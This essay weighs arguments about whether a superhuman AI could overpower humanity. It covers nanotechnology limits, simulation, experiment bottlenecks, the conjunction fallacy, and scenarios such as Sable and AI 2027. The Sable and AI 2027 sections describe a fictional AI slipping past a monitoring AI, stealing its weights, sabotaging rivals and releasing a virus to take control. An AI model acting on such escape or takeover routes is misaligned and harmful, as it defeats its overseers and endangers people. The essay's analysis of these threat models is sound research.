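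People have tried to build this technology, and what happened is the best evidence of how hard it is. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), a history by a computational physicist, follows a collaboration that Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned to place a few atoms on a diamond surface, then assemble complex structures, then run many assemblers in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to sell factories by 2030.

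Nearly all of their work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool can't grip single atoms by friction, so it has to bond with them chemically and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and ripping your hand away. In the simulation, the version with a germanium tip failed four times out of five because the atoms came away with the tool. The silicon version always failed. Two tools that touched could also fuse and become useless. A later paper with a more advanced simulation reported that the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

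Only one experimental group joined, under the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It spent ten months on diamond from 2008 and got a few blurred images. Researchers have to see a surface to place atoms on it, and diamond is so hard that a damaged microscope tip has to go to a metal sample for repair and back again. The group switched to silicon, where it flipped a mechanical switch made of atoms. Moriarty told titotal that although researchers had been moving single atoms for 33 years, nobody had yet built even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure that way. titotal guessed that at the 2023 rate of research, factories like Drexler's were at least 60 years off, if they were possible at all.

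This evidence comes from one small, underfunded project, but it shows the kind of obstacle that theory tends to miss. The published calculations about tool tips gave no indication that repairing the microscope would be the hard part.

### Can simulation replace the laboratory?

An AI that could simulate everything accurately would need few experiments, and physicists already know the equations that govern atoms. The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to solve them. On a grid with 10 points along each of the three dimensions, an exact description of N electrons needs a number for every possible arrangement of them, or 10^(3N) numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Just storing their state would take 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

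Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, is based on how densely the electrons are spread instead of on every arrangement of them. The computation it requires grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of the system takes about eight times as much, which is manageable. But the errors can be larger than the energy difference that decides whether a reaction happens, so contradictory results like the two for the germanium tool are to be expected.

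People who expect an AI to overcome this reasonably answer that a designer can choose the easy cases. An AI could look for a few building blocks whose behaviour is especially predictable, simulate those with a lot of computation, and then design larger machines using simple rules about the blocks, without needing to predict what every molecule does. Chip designers work this way, simulating a transistor in detail once and then treating it as a switch.

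Critics reply that chip designers can do this because engineers have tested transistors by the billion. A new circuit board often works the first time because every part behaves as described in its data sheet. Nanomachine parts have no data sheets yet, and writing them would require testing real parts. The critics seem right to me that a first working nanomachine would need some experiments, but their argument doesn't establish whether it would need a hundred or a hundred million.

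### What happened with proteins

Yudkowsky replied to one of these critics that in 2008 people told him it was incredibly unlikely that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. So many weak forces pull on the chain at once that predicting the shape looked hopeless. Yudkowsky had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict how specially chosen proteins fold. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that could only predict protein shapes, came close to solving the problem for natural proteins in general.

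Structural biologists test such claims blind in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years, competitors try to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2024 round, in which 110 groups took part.

| Problem | How well the best methods did in 2024 |
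|---|---|
| Single proteins | For most, as close to the measured shape as errors in the measurement allow |
| Several proteins joined together | About 0.8 out of 1 for predicting which parts touch, after huge gains in 2022 |
| Antibodies attached to their targets | An impressive new method still did poorly on three of eight |
| Drug-like molecules attached to proteins | Much better than older methods, but often short of experimental accuracy |
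| RNA | Very poor unless someone has already measured a similar molecule |
| Molecules that switch between shapes | Usually poor, though there were few test cases |

Some of these gaps have narrowed since. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company, announced a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test with drug-like molecules. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* describes the addition of almost two million predicted complexes to a public database. But CASP is still asking laboratories for antibodies, RNA and shape-changing molecules for its 2026 round, because AI methods fall short on them.

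AlphaFold's success is strong evidence against the argument that a problem is too complicated for an AI because it has many interacting parts. It is weaker evidence against the critics of nanotechnology, because AlphaFold learned from protein shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that AI does badly on RNA mainly because there are far fewer measured RNA structures to learn from. There are no measured structures for machines like Drexler's.

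Designing a new protein that does a job is also harder than predicting the shape of a natural one, but AI has made progress here too. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, reported using its model to design proteins that attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. The computer search took days instead of months or years, and laboratory tests then confirmed that the proteins worked. Laboratory work is still needed, but much less of it.

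Drexler thinks this has removed a forty-year-old obstacle. He proposed in 1981 that designed proteins could serve as the first tools for building better tools. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he still describes a long chain of required developments, from systems of proteins through several further generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to set the pace. Even so, he thinks the prospect matters less than people suppose, because ordinary robotics and automated research would have similar effects.

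### Waiting for results

In If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain the limit with a shopping trip. It takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if a share w of a project's time goes on waiting and thinking becomes s times as fast, then

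speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligences could think at least 10,000 times as fast as people. Suppose nanotechnology would take human researchers 60 years, which is titotal's figure. If a fifth of that time is unavoidable waiting for experiments, an AI thinking 10,000 times as fast would need about 12 years. If only a hundredth is, it would need about seven months. An AI thinking a million times as fast as people would need almost as long in both cases.

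So the dispute is over w, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a clever researcher can shrink it. An AI could find the answer in old data, run many quick tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of its guesses is true. The designers of the first GPS satellites hedged this way by fitting clocks with and without Einstein's correction. Planners expected the Human Genome Project to take 15 years, but it finished in 13, having used better equipment to map most of the genome in the last two. Astronomers took eight years to test general relativity on new observations, but careful thinkers could already see that it was right, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

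Those are good examples of reducing w, but the approach works better in some fields than in others. Einstein could use Mercury because astronomers had already measured its orbit. Moriarty's group could not have learned from old measurements how to keep a microscope tip intact on diamond. A better thinker might have chosen silicon from the start and saved ten months, but that would only have reduced the number of attempts from two to one.

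titotal and Kokotajlo argued about exactly this in the comments on titotal's history. They agreed that some self-copying machine more impressive than a bacterium is almost certainly possible, each giving it around 95 per cent. They disagreed about diamond, to which Kokotajlo gave 80 per cent and titotal 10 at most, and above all about speed. Kokotajlo put the chance that a million superintelligences could build a very powerful nanofactory of some kind within a few years at roughly 50 per cent. Given his 95 per cent for possibility, he must have thought the chance of their managing it in time, if it could be done at all, was about 53 per cent. He admitted that the 50 was a guess and said titotal's numbers were too.

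titotal's main objection was that an AI which relies on people in laboratories has to work at their pace, while an AI that wants an automated laboratory first needs people to build it. Kokotajlo thought that a million superintelligences with an obedient nation to help them could build one in a year or two. titotal asked whether nobody in that nation would tip off the rest of the world. Kokotajlo had already granted that working in secret would make the job significantly harder. The longer the building takes, then, the more the AI depends on having gained control of people beforehand, by persuasion or otherwise.

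*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a broader reason for pessimism about AIs that improve themselves in isolation. It argues that AIs get good at whatever they can practise, and that for most tasks no record of anyone doing them exists in a form a model can learn from. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. One such task is choosing the drone design that would most help Ukraine's army. As a comparison, Reed describes his plans for a twelve-hour board game, which he prepares for weeks and which fail in the first five minutes. But an AI with a laboratory can create the missing examples itself, which is slow but doesn't require selling the AI to half the economy. Reed's argument is strongest against an AI that plans to develop a finished weapon entirely inside a data centre.

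### Things that sounded impossible

In 2026 Yudkowsky published a quiz-show dialogue based on drafts he had discarded from the book. A host asks two contestants, a sceptic and a computer security veteran, whether a superintelligence could do various things. Several of them turn out to be things that ordinary people or nature have already done.

Researchers recovered a 378-bit secret key from a Samsung phone by pointing an iPhone at the power light of some speakers plugged into the same USB hub, an attack that a sceptic would probably have dismissed. When the phone computes with the key, the power it draws changes very slightly, which makes the light flicker. A phone camera normally records 60 frames a second, but it reads each frame line by line, so it can detect much faster flickers.

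Another question is whether a program can write to memory despite a mathematical proof that it can't. It can, through an attack called Rowhammer, which reads some memory cells so fast that electrical interference changes their neighbours. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the cells didn't affect one another. Researchers have also made a computer with no wireless parts transmit on mobile phone frequencies by controlling how it used its memory. Yudkowsky allows for some limits. When the host asks about travelling much faster than light, the sceptic replies that nobody can know, but the old hand says even a superintelligence couldn't do it, partly because aliens would otherwise have filled the universe by now. Several readers pointed out that the universe would look just as empty if life were extremely rare.

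The dialogue shows that "I can't see how anybody could do that" is poor evidence that nobody can, especially from someone outside the field. A defender who relies on a sealed computer should take this seriously. The dialogue is much less useful for estimating how likely a particular feat is to be possible, because it draws its surprising answers from known successes. A quiz about turning lead into gold with chemistry, perpetual motion machines and cheap fusion power by 1980 would have the opposite effect, since the sceptic would be right every time. The tricks also needed favourable conditions. The phone had to keep using its key for about an hour, and the computer without wireless parts needed a hacked phone close by to pick up its signal.

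Rowhammer worked because the real chip did something that the mathematical model left out, which is a problem for both sides. An AI that designs a machine from a model has the same problem, and its machine may not work. People who know their hardware by experience would then have the advantage.

### Pick a technology and do the sums

Epoch AI's July 2026 proposal would use estimates instead of arguments about whether such feats sound plausible. The technology has to be specific, such as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward. Researchers can change the assumptions about how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machines they control to see which ones matter.

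Epoch AI starts with weaker AIs to answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AIs no better than top human experts could build nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could, which would make the forecast much firmer. If the expert-level AIs could not, smarter ones still might, but people would learn which extra ability the forecast depends on.

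Epoch AI knew of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of energy. Binder, a physicist by training, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy using known methods could double its output about once a year. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, he asks how much faster energy production could grow with better technology. He bases this on the payback time, which is how long an energy source takes to produce the energy used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all the energy goes into new panels and nothing else limits growth, the number of panels takes at least about 0.69 times as long to double, or seven days.

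Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel needs to last only a year. Binder designs a plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and has light-absorbing layers half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the time needed to generate the energy used in production falls to 10.4 days. After adding the energy needed to build the factories, and delays, he gets a doubling time of 16 days at best. Across four versions of the design, with up to 12 days of delay at each link in the supply chain, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

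Readers can check Binder's assumptions. He assumes unlimited robot labour. His batteries need a catalyst to work for a year, but researchers have tested it only for hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, less than three doublings from the world's present 18, so later panels would need other sources or different materials. He says that making complicated things such as computer chips may limit the economy more than energy does. Starting from today's industries would also slow growth, and he estimates that the first doubling of energy production would take about four years.

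A note posted with Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, objects that his analyses show explosive growth is possible but say very little about how likely it is. That is fair, and it applies to every such calculation back to Feynman's. Binder's figures are still useful for forecasting conflict because they set a limit on how fast an economy could grow. They suggest that even nanotechnology would take weeks to double an economy that had to store power overnight and send it across a country, since it would face the same costs for batteries and cables. Tiny machines that did everything locally might take several days. Drexler's one-hour figure is for copying a single small factory, and a forecaster can't simply scale it up to a country. Solar fields doubling every two weeks would be visible from space, so an AI could hardly surprise anyone with them.

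### Where no laboratory is needed

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to bring the fastest progress in fields that people can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. They did not name specific theorems. By August 2026, as Binder noted, AI systems had begun producing original proofs on long-standing open problems. These proofs fit the forecast well, as did the results of that autumn.

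In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a set of short conditions. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on the hypothesis. The AI found a faster method, with a proof that a computer had checked line by line. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. One of its models had found the central method without human help.

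The other result concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n^3 steps for two n-by-n tables, and decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. In November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier explained that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows takes about a trillion steps with the school method, a billion with an exponent of 9/4, and would take a hundred million with an exponent of 2.

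A forecaster who said in 2025 that AI would soon settle famous questions like these was right. If she had also predicted the answers, she would probably have followed expert opinion, said that the hypothesis was true and the exponent was 2, and been wrong both times. This is an example outside chess of Vingean uncertainty, in which a forecaster can be more confident of the general result than of the particular discoveries. The first result showed that a barrier experts had relied on didn't exist. The second showed that there is a barrier where many had hoped for none, and no intelligence can get past it.

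Mathematics suits an AI unusually well, though. It can try a huge number of ideas without buying anything, it can use a proof checker to find out immediately whether each one works, and nobody is trying to stop it. Some of the benefit may spread to the sciences. For instance, much of the computing time in density functional theory goes to matrix operations, so the new method could speed up large simulations if it proves fast at practical sizes. It wouldn't make the approximation more accurate, however, and the germanium tool went wrong because the approximation was inaccurate.

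Hacking is more like mathematics than any other skill an AI might use to gain power. An AI can copy a program and attack the copy as often as it likes, and it knows immediately when an attack succeeds. The mathematical results are therefore better evidence that a superhuman AI could break into the world's computers than that it could build a new weapon. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under export controls, days after its release, because of its strong hacking abilities. Hacking is still harder than proving theorems, because defenders can change their software or unplug a machine, and the AI may not have an exact copy of the system it wants to enter.

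## Use detailed scenarios for what they can show

Anyone who forecasts that a superhuman AI would win is soon asked how. If she names no route, the forecast sounds empty. If she says the AI would steal money, hire a laboratory and release a virus, critics point out that banks trace stolen money and laboratories check their customers. If she replaces the laboratory with a drone factory, the discussion turns to drones. Eventually the audience decides she has lost the argument, without asking whether an AI that plans better than she does would have thought of something better.

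A forecaster who drops a route whenever somebody finds a fault in it, but never becomes less confident that the AI would gain the upper hand, wasn't basing her forecast on the routes. This also puts her critics in a bad position, because they can't change her mind by refuting routes.

Much of this comes from confusion about what the scenario is for. People use scenarios in three ways, and an objection that rules out one use may not matter for another.

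| Use | What the author claims | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound example | A superhuman AI could do at least this well | A step that can't work and that nothing could replace |
| Forecast | Events will go roughly like this | Too many uncertain steps, or events that go differently |
| Planning aid | People who prepare for this will be better off | Preparations that cost a lot and help in no other case |

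An AI that plans better than the author would drop the author's plan only for one with a better chance, so the AI's chance of winning is at least as high as the plan's chance of success. If the plan would work one time in three, the AI could win at least one time in three. But a plan that would fail because of a hidden flaw doesn't show that the AI could win.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a scenario has an AI escape to rented servers, earn money, recruit helpers, build a weapon in secret and use it before anyone can respond. If each of these five steps has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the probability of the whole scenario is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. The scenario is probably false even though each step is likely. With ten such steps, its probability would be about 0.11.

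Readers tend to find a story more convincing when it has more detail, even though adding detail can't make it more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked people to rank eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but people ranked it higher. They did the same with a similar combined statement about a dull man called Bill. The combined statement ranked higher in all 12 comparisons, which covered people with no training in statistics, people with some, and doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses. When people were offered only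 the two statements about Linda, 85 per cent chose the longer one, according to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010).

The same thing happens without any personality to judge. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the typical estimate was 13.4. When other people were asked about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, the typical estimate was 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily.

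Professional forecasters made this mistake too. *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment with 115 analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability. The invasion made the break seem plausible, but requiring it excluded a break for any other reason. Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* advises forecasters to be wary of the word "and" and to cut the probability by at least a factor of four when they see it. That is too blunt as a general rule, since some details are nearly certain if the rest of the story is true, but forecasters are right to lower the probability when a scenario adds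 details.

Charness and colleagues repeated the Linda experiment and found that fewer people committed the conjunction fallacy when offered small rewards for correct answers. The share fell sharply when people could talk the problem over, particularly in groups of three, according to the abstract of *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*. Someone who reads an AI takeover story alone and finds it gripping should probably discuss it with two other people before estimating its probability.

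#### When multiplying misleads

Yudkowsky has also warned against the opposite mistake. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* cites the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent.

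According to Arbital, Silver judged the later stages by his August opinion of Trump, when he should have asked what he would think of a Trump who had already won every earlier stage. The low overall figure may still have been reasonable. If we keep the first four stages at 50 per cent each and use the markets' 75 per cent for the last two together, the total rises only from 1.6 to 4.7 per cent.

The same correction can be much larger for an AI. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that the AI is a brilliant planner, which completes any step 95 per cent of the time, and a 25 per cent chance that it is a mediocre one, which completes any step 35 per cent of the time. Before the contest, each step taken alone has a probability of 0.8, and multiplying the probabilities of five steps gives 0.33. The correct probability of completing all five is 0.58, because an AI that has completed four steps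 is almost certainly the brilliant planner and so has about a 95 per cent chance at the fifth.

A list of steps can also leave out the AI's alternatives. If a scenario has five steps, each with a probability of 0.8, the scenario exactly as written has a probability of 0.33. But if the AI has an even chance of getting round any step that fails, it gets past each step with a probability of 0.9, and past all five with a probability of 0.59. A critic who multiplies the steps has therefore refuted the scenario as a forecast, but not necessarily the claim that the AI would win.

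Multiplying the conditional probabilities of a scenario's stages is correct, and a forecaster who gives it up has no way to notice that a story with twelve uncertain steps is unlikely. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should do it and calls it "a doomed methodology". People do tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic who lists enough stages can make almost anything look impossible. It is better to keep multiplying, and to ask whether the AI really needs each step and how likely that step would seem if all the earlier ones had worked.

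### Adding up the routes

A conjunctive claim needs every part to be true, whereas a disjunctive claim needs only one. "The AI would win by persuasion or by a new weapon" is disjunctive, so adding another route can only raise its probability. How much it rises depends on how the routes are related. Suppose that one route would work with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.4:

| How the routes are related | Chance that at least one works |
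|---|---|
| They never work in the same case | 0.70 |
| They are independent | 0.58 |
| Both need the same condition, which holds half the time | 0.46 |
| The less likely route works only when the other does | 0.40 |

In the third row, the condition might be that the AI can run somewhere nobody can switch it off. If it holds, the two routes work independently with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8, so the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.92. The condition has a probability of 0.5 and neither route works without it, so the overall probability is 0.46. Each route alone still has its original probability of 0.3 or 0.4.

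The difference grows as the list gets longer. If the routes are independent, adding another with probability 0.4 raises the total from 0.58 to 0.75. If the new route also needs the shared condition, the total rises only from 0.46 to 0.49, and it can't exceed 0.5 however many routes are added. Listing many routes is therefore a weak argument if critics are right that the routes share a bottleneck.

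A forecaster can check whether the routes are independent or share a condition by imagining that one has failed and asking whether she now thinks the others are less likely. If the routes are independent and she learns that the less likely one failed, the other's probability stays at 0.4. If they share the condition, the failure suggests that the condition doesn't hold, and the other's probability drops to 0.23.

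People are also bad at estimating these probabilities intuitively. Farnam Street, a blog about decision-making, quotes Kahneman on the tendency to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and to underestimate the chance that at least one will. People start from the probability of a single event and don't adjust far enough. The blog's example is an aeroplane with 2,000 parts, each of which works 99 per cent of the time, and it puts the chance that at least one part fails at 86 per cent. That figure is roughly right for 200 parts, but with 2,000 a failure is practically certain.

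Just as a sceptic can lower the total probability by splitting a scenario into many stages, somebody who wants a high total can raise it by listing many routes. If she lists twelve independent routes and gives each a modest-sounding 10 per cent, the AI's total chance of winning is 72 per cent. At 2 per cent each, it is 22 per cent. Few people can tell a 10 per cent chance from a 2 per cent chance when they judge something that has never happened.

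#### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky made an early case for disjunctions in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, part of his 2008 debate with Hanson. He quoted the remark that no lawyer tells a jury that the defendant killed the victim to hide an embezzlement, or out of jealousy, or in revenge for a blocked promotion. A list of three possible motives sounds weaker than a single motive, although it is more likely to include the true one. Yudkowsky tried to do the opposite of what lawyers do, asking of each possible future whether anything prohibited it, and he expected to find few that had to happen. He also checked whether an argument still made sense when he shortened it to fit on a T-shirt. If it did, it probably didn't need all its details to be true at once.

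He called his other device an "antiprediction", a claim that sounds bold but only corrects a mistake about the odds. A man on the street said his chances in a new Australian lottery were fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. Telling him he won't win only corrects the mistake of treating one combination of numbers as half of all the possibilities. Similarly, "aliens won't look like humans" sounds specific only because television has made people pay too much attention to one body plan.

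Yudkowsky then applied this to how fast an AI might improve itself past human level. A processor of the time performed about two billion steps a second. He thought an AI that took off at all would probably need either fewer than 10^15 steps, which would take under a week, or more than 10^19, which would take over a century, because the range between them is fairly narrow. He admitted this was a naive version of the argument.

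But whether a range is narrow depends on the scale. If we count in powers of ten from one second to the age of the universe, the stretch from a week to a century takes up about a fifth of the range. On a calendar of the next two hundred years, it takes up half. Someone who looked at how long research projects usually last would put nearly all the probability there. The man with the lottery ticket chose the wrong set of equally likely cases, and anyone who makes an antiprediction has to choose a set too. The way lottery balls are drawn determines the right set, but we have no comparable way to count the possible outcomes of a conflict between people and an AI.

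The first commenter on the post found a simpler fault. The commenter wrote that when other people in the debate said outcomes besides a sudden takeoff were possible, Yudkowsky kept replying with arguments that a sudden takeoff was possible, as if they proved it was inevitable. The complaint seems fair to me. Asking whether a future is prohibited shows which outcomes deserve some probability. To say that one of them is nearly certain, a forecaster also has to show that the others deserve almost none.

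### Sable

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells the story of Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic with a new technique that makes it much cleverer when it runs on more chips at once. Galvanic sets it to work on hard mathematics and has a smaller AI watch for dangerous thoughts, but Sable drifts into a way of thinking that the smaller AI doesn't recognise. It passes its aims on to the version that Galvanic sells to the public. Some copies of that version then steal the original model, pay for computers with stolen cryptocurrency and recruit people, including some who believe Sable is their boyfriend. Sable also secretly sabotages rival companies.

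Sable still needs people to maintain its data centres, so it doesn't kill everyone at this stage. It releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and, a month later, gives people an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Governments give Sable enormous computing power to look for cures, and AIs take over the work of the sick. Eventually Sable makes itself superintelligent. It no longer needs people once it has enough robots to keep the power on or has invented nanotechnology.

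Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a plausible story, not a prediction. In *Why did you pick this setup?* (If Anyone Builds It), they explain that they chose a story that was easy to write, and set it close to the present to avoid making up decades of technology. They expect the real future to be so strange that it would look absurd in a book, and call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* (If Anyone Builds It), they add that they deliberately picked an especially slow and comprehensible version, when they could have had Galvanic simply tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Most of the story is therefore a lower-bound example, but If Anyone Builds It calls the ending their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible.

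Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, criticized the plot in his review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He thinks the new technique for running on more chips comes out of nowhere, and that it turns an ordinary story in which many competing AIs slowly improve into one in which a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and more moderate forecasters disagree largely about which of these will happen. Alexander argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares consider the technique likely, they should defend it at more length, and that otherwise they have rigged the scenario.

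This objection is better than the usual complaint that some detail sounds far-fetched. It doesn't matter whether Sable steals cryptocurrency or earns money honestly, because the story ends the same way. Its sudden, secret superiority does matter, because without it Galvanic and its competitors would have time to notice and respond. To find out whether a detail matters, a reader can replace it with something more ordinary and see whether the AI still wins. Sable still wins if robots replace nanotechnology at the end, but it's less clear that it wins if its early advantage is less sudden or secret.

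Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred stories of different paths to ruin would be more convincing than one. They sketch three other ways the story could begin. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning makes AIs much more generally intelligent. In another, progress stalls for a decade until researchers find a better method. In the last, AIs improve gradually and spread through the economy until, on an ordinary day, they reach the point where they would succeed in taking over if they acted together.

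These are different ways for a very capable AI to arrive. They all assume that it would then win, so they don't make that step any more probable. Even a hundred stories about the conflict itself would show only that there are a hundred ways to lose, unless somebody had looked equally hard for ways to hold out. Yudkowsky and Soares invite sceptics to do this by writing their own detailed stories in which things go well. In their experience, such stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. This is a good exercise, but they are judging the results themselves.

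### AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AIs automate more and more of its research until they become superintelligent. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the scenario their best guess and gave "predictive accuracy" as their goal, so we can judge it as a forecast. But they also described it as one of many possible futures, and compared writing it to predicting how a third world war would go. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people, and wrote two endings, one where the race continues and one where it slows down. The year in the title was the one they considered most likely, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

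In Alexander's description, the AI in *AI 2027* slowly becomes misaligned during internal testing. The company releases it for the usual reasons, and people gradually hand it control of the economy because it makes economic sense. Alexander thinks writers no longer need an elaborate hack to explain how an AI gets onto the internet or into a factory, since companies compete to give it access. He's right about access, but writers still have to explain how an AI that already runs much of the economy would defeat people who had turned against it.

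*AI 2027* is unusual because it contains dozens of dated claims, and people have been checking them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that its numerical measures were advancing at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace, while most of its descriptions were on schedule. Some of the results, including later ones, are easy to compare:

| *AI 2027* | What happened |
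|---|---|
| AI scores 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
| The leading company reaches annual revenue of $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI got there in October |
| Its rivals are three to nine months behind | Zero to two months |
| The Chinese government merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |

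In spring 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside count, listed 27 of 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. The rest were still emerging or too early to test. Forecasters at FutureSearch had expected slower progress and found the scenario farfetched in 2025. A year later, they said many of its specific predictions looked scarily close to reality.

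Estimates of how AI progress compares with *AI 2027* have kept changing. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the forecast pace and identified public attention to AI as the forecast's worst miss. Then METR, an independent group that assesses AI risks, spent 11 weeks examining data inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if this is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. They now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers in 2027.

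Others read the evidence differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that things are speeding up but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at internal records from OpenAI and Google. AIs succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He concludes that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks AIs can do by a factor of more than 100. He acknowledges that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, but argues that the gap is widening because real performance is growing much more slowly than the forecasts assumed.

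All these checks concern how fast AI improves, the part of the scenario that has had time to happen. They show that Kokotajlo and his colleagues are good judges of AI progress, or at least better than many of the people who dismissed them, but they are very little evidence about who would win a conflict. The scenario's early sections contain no conflict, so someone could predict every revenue figure and test score correctly and still be wrong about who would win one.

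### Preparing for particular routes

A scenario can be useful for planning even if it's unlikely. A fire drill for a kitchen fire can reveal that the back door is locked, which also helps people who later have to escape a fire in the basement. Kokotajlo and colleagues make a similar case for their own scenario, noting that the American military simulates a war over Taiwan. Writing down a whole sequence of events makes people notice questions they would otherwise miss.

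Defenders have to name routes because their defences are specific. A laboratory's checks on orders for dangerous DNA, for example, don't protect a power grid. But the benefit of blocking one route depends on the others. In the earlier example with two independent routes, completely blocking the one with probability 0.3 lowers the AI's chances from 0.58 to 0.40. If the two routes share a condition, blocking that route lowers them only from 0.46 to 0.40, because when it is open to the AI, the other usually is too. Removing the shared condition lowers them to zero. Defenders therefore gain the most when the routes share a condition that somebody finds and guards.

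#### RAND's three routes

RAND, an American research organisation, looked for such requirements in a 2025 study of human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team asked whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. They were sceptical and hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove this using three known dangers.

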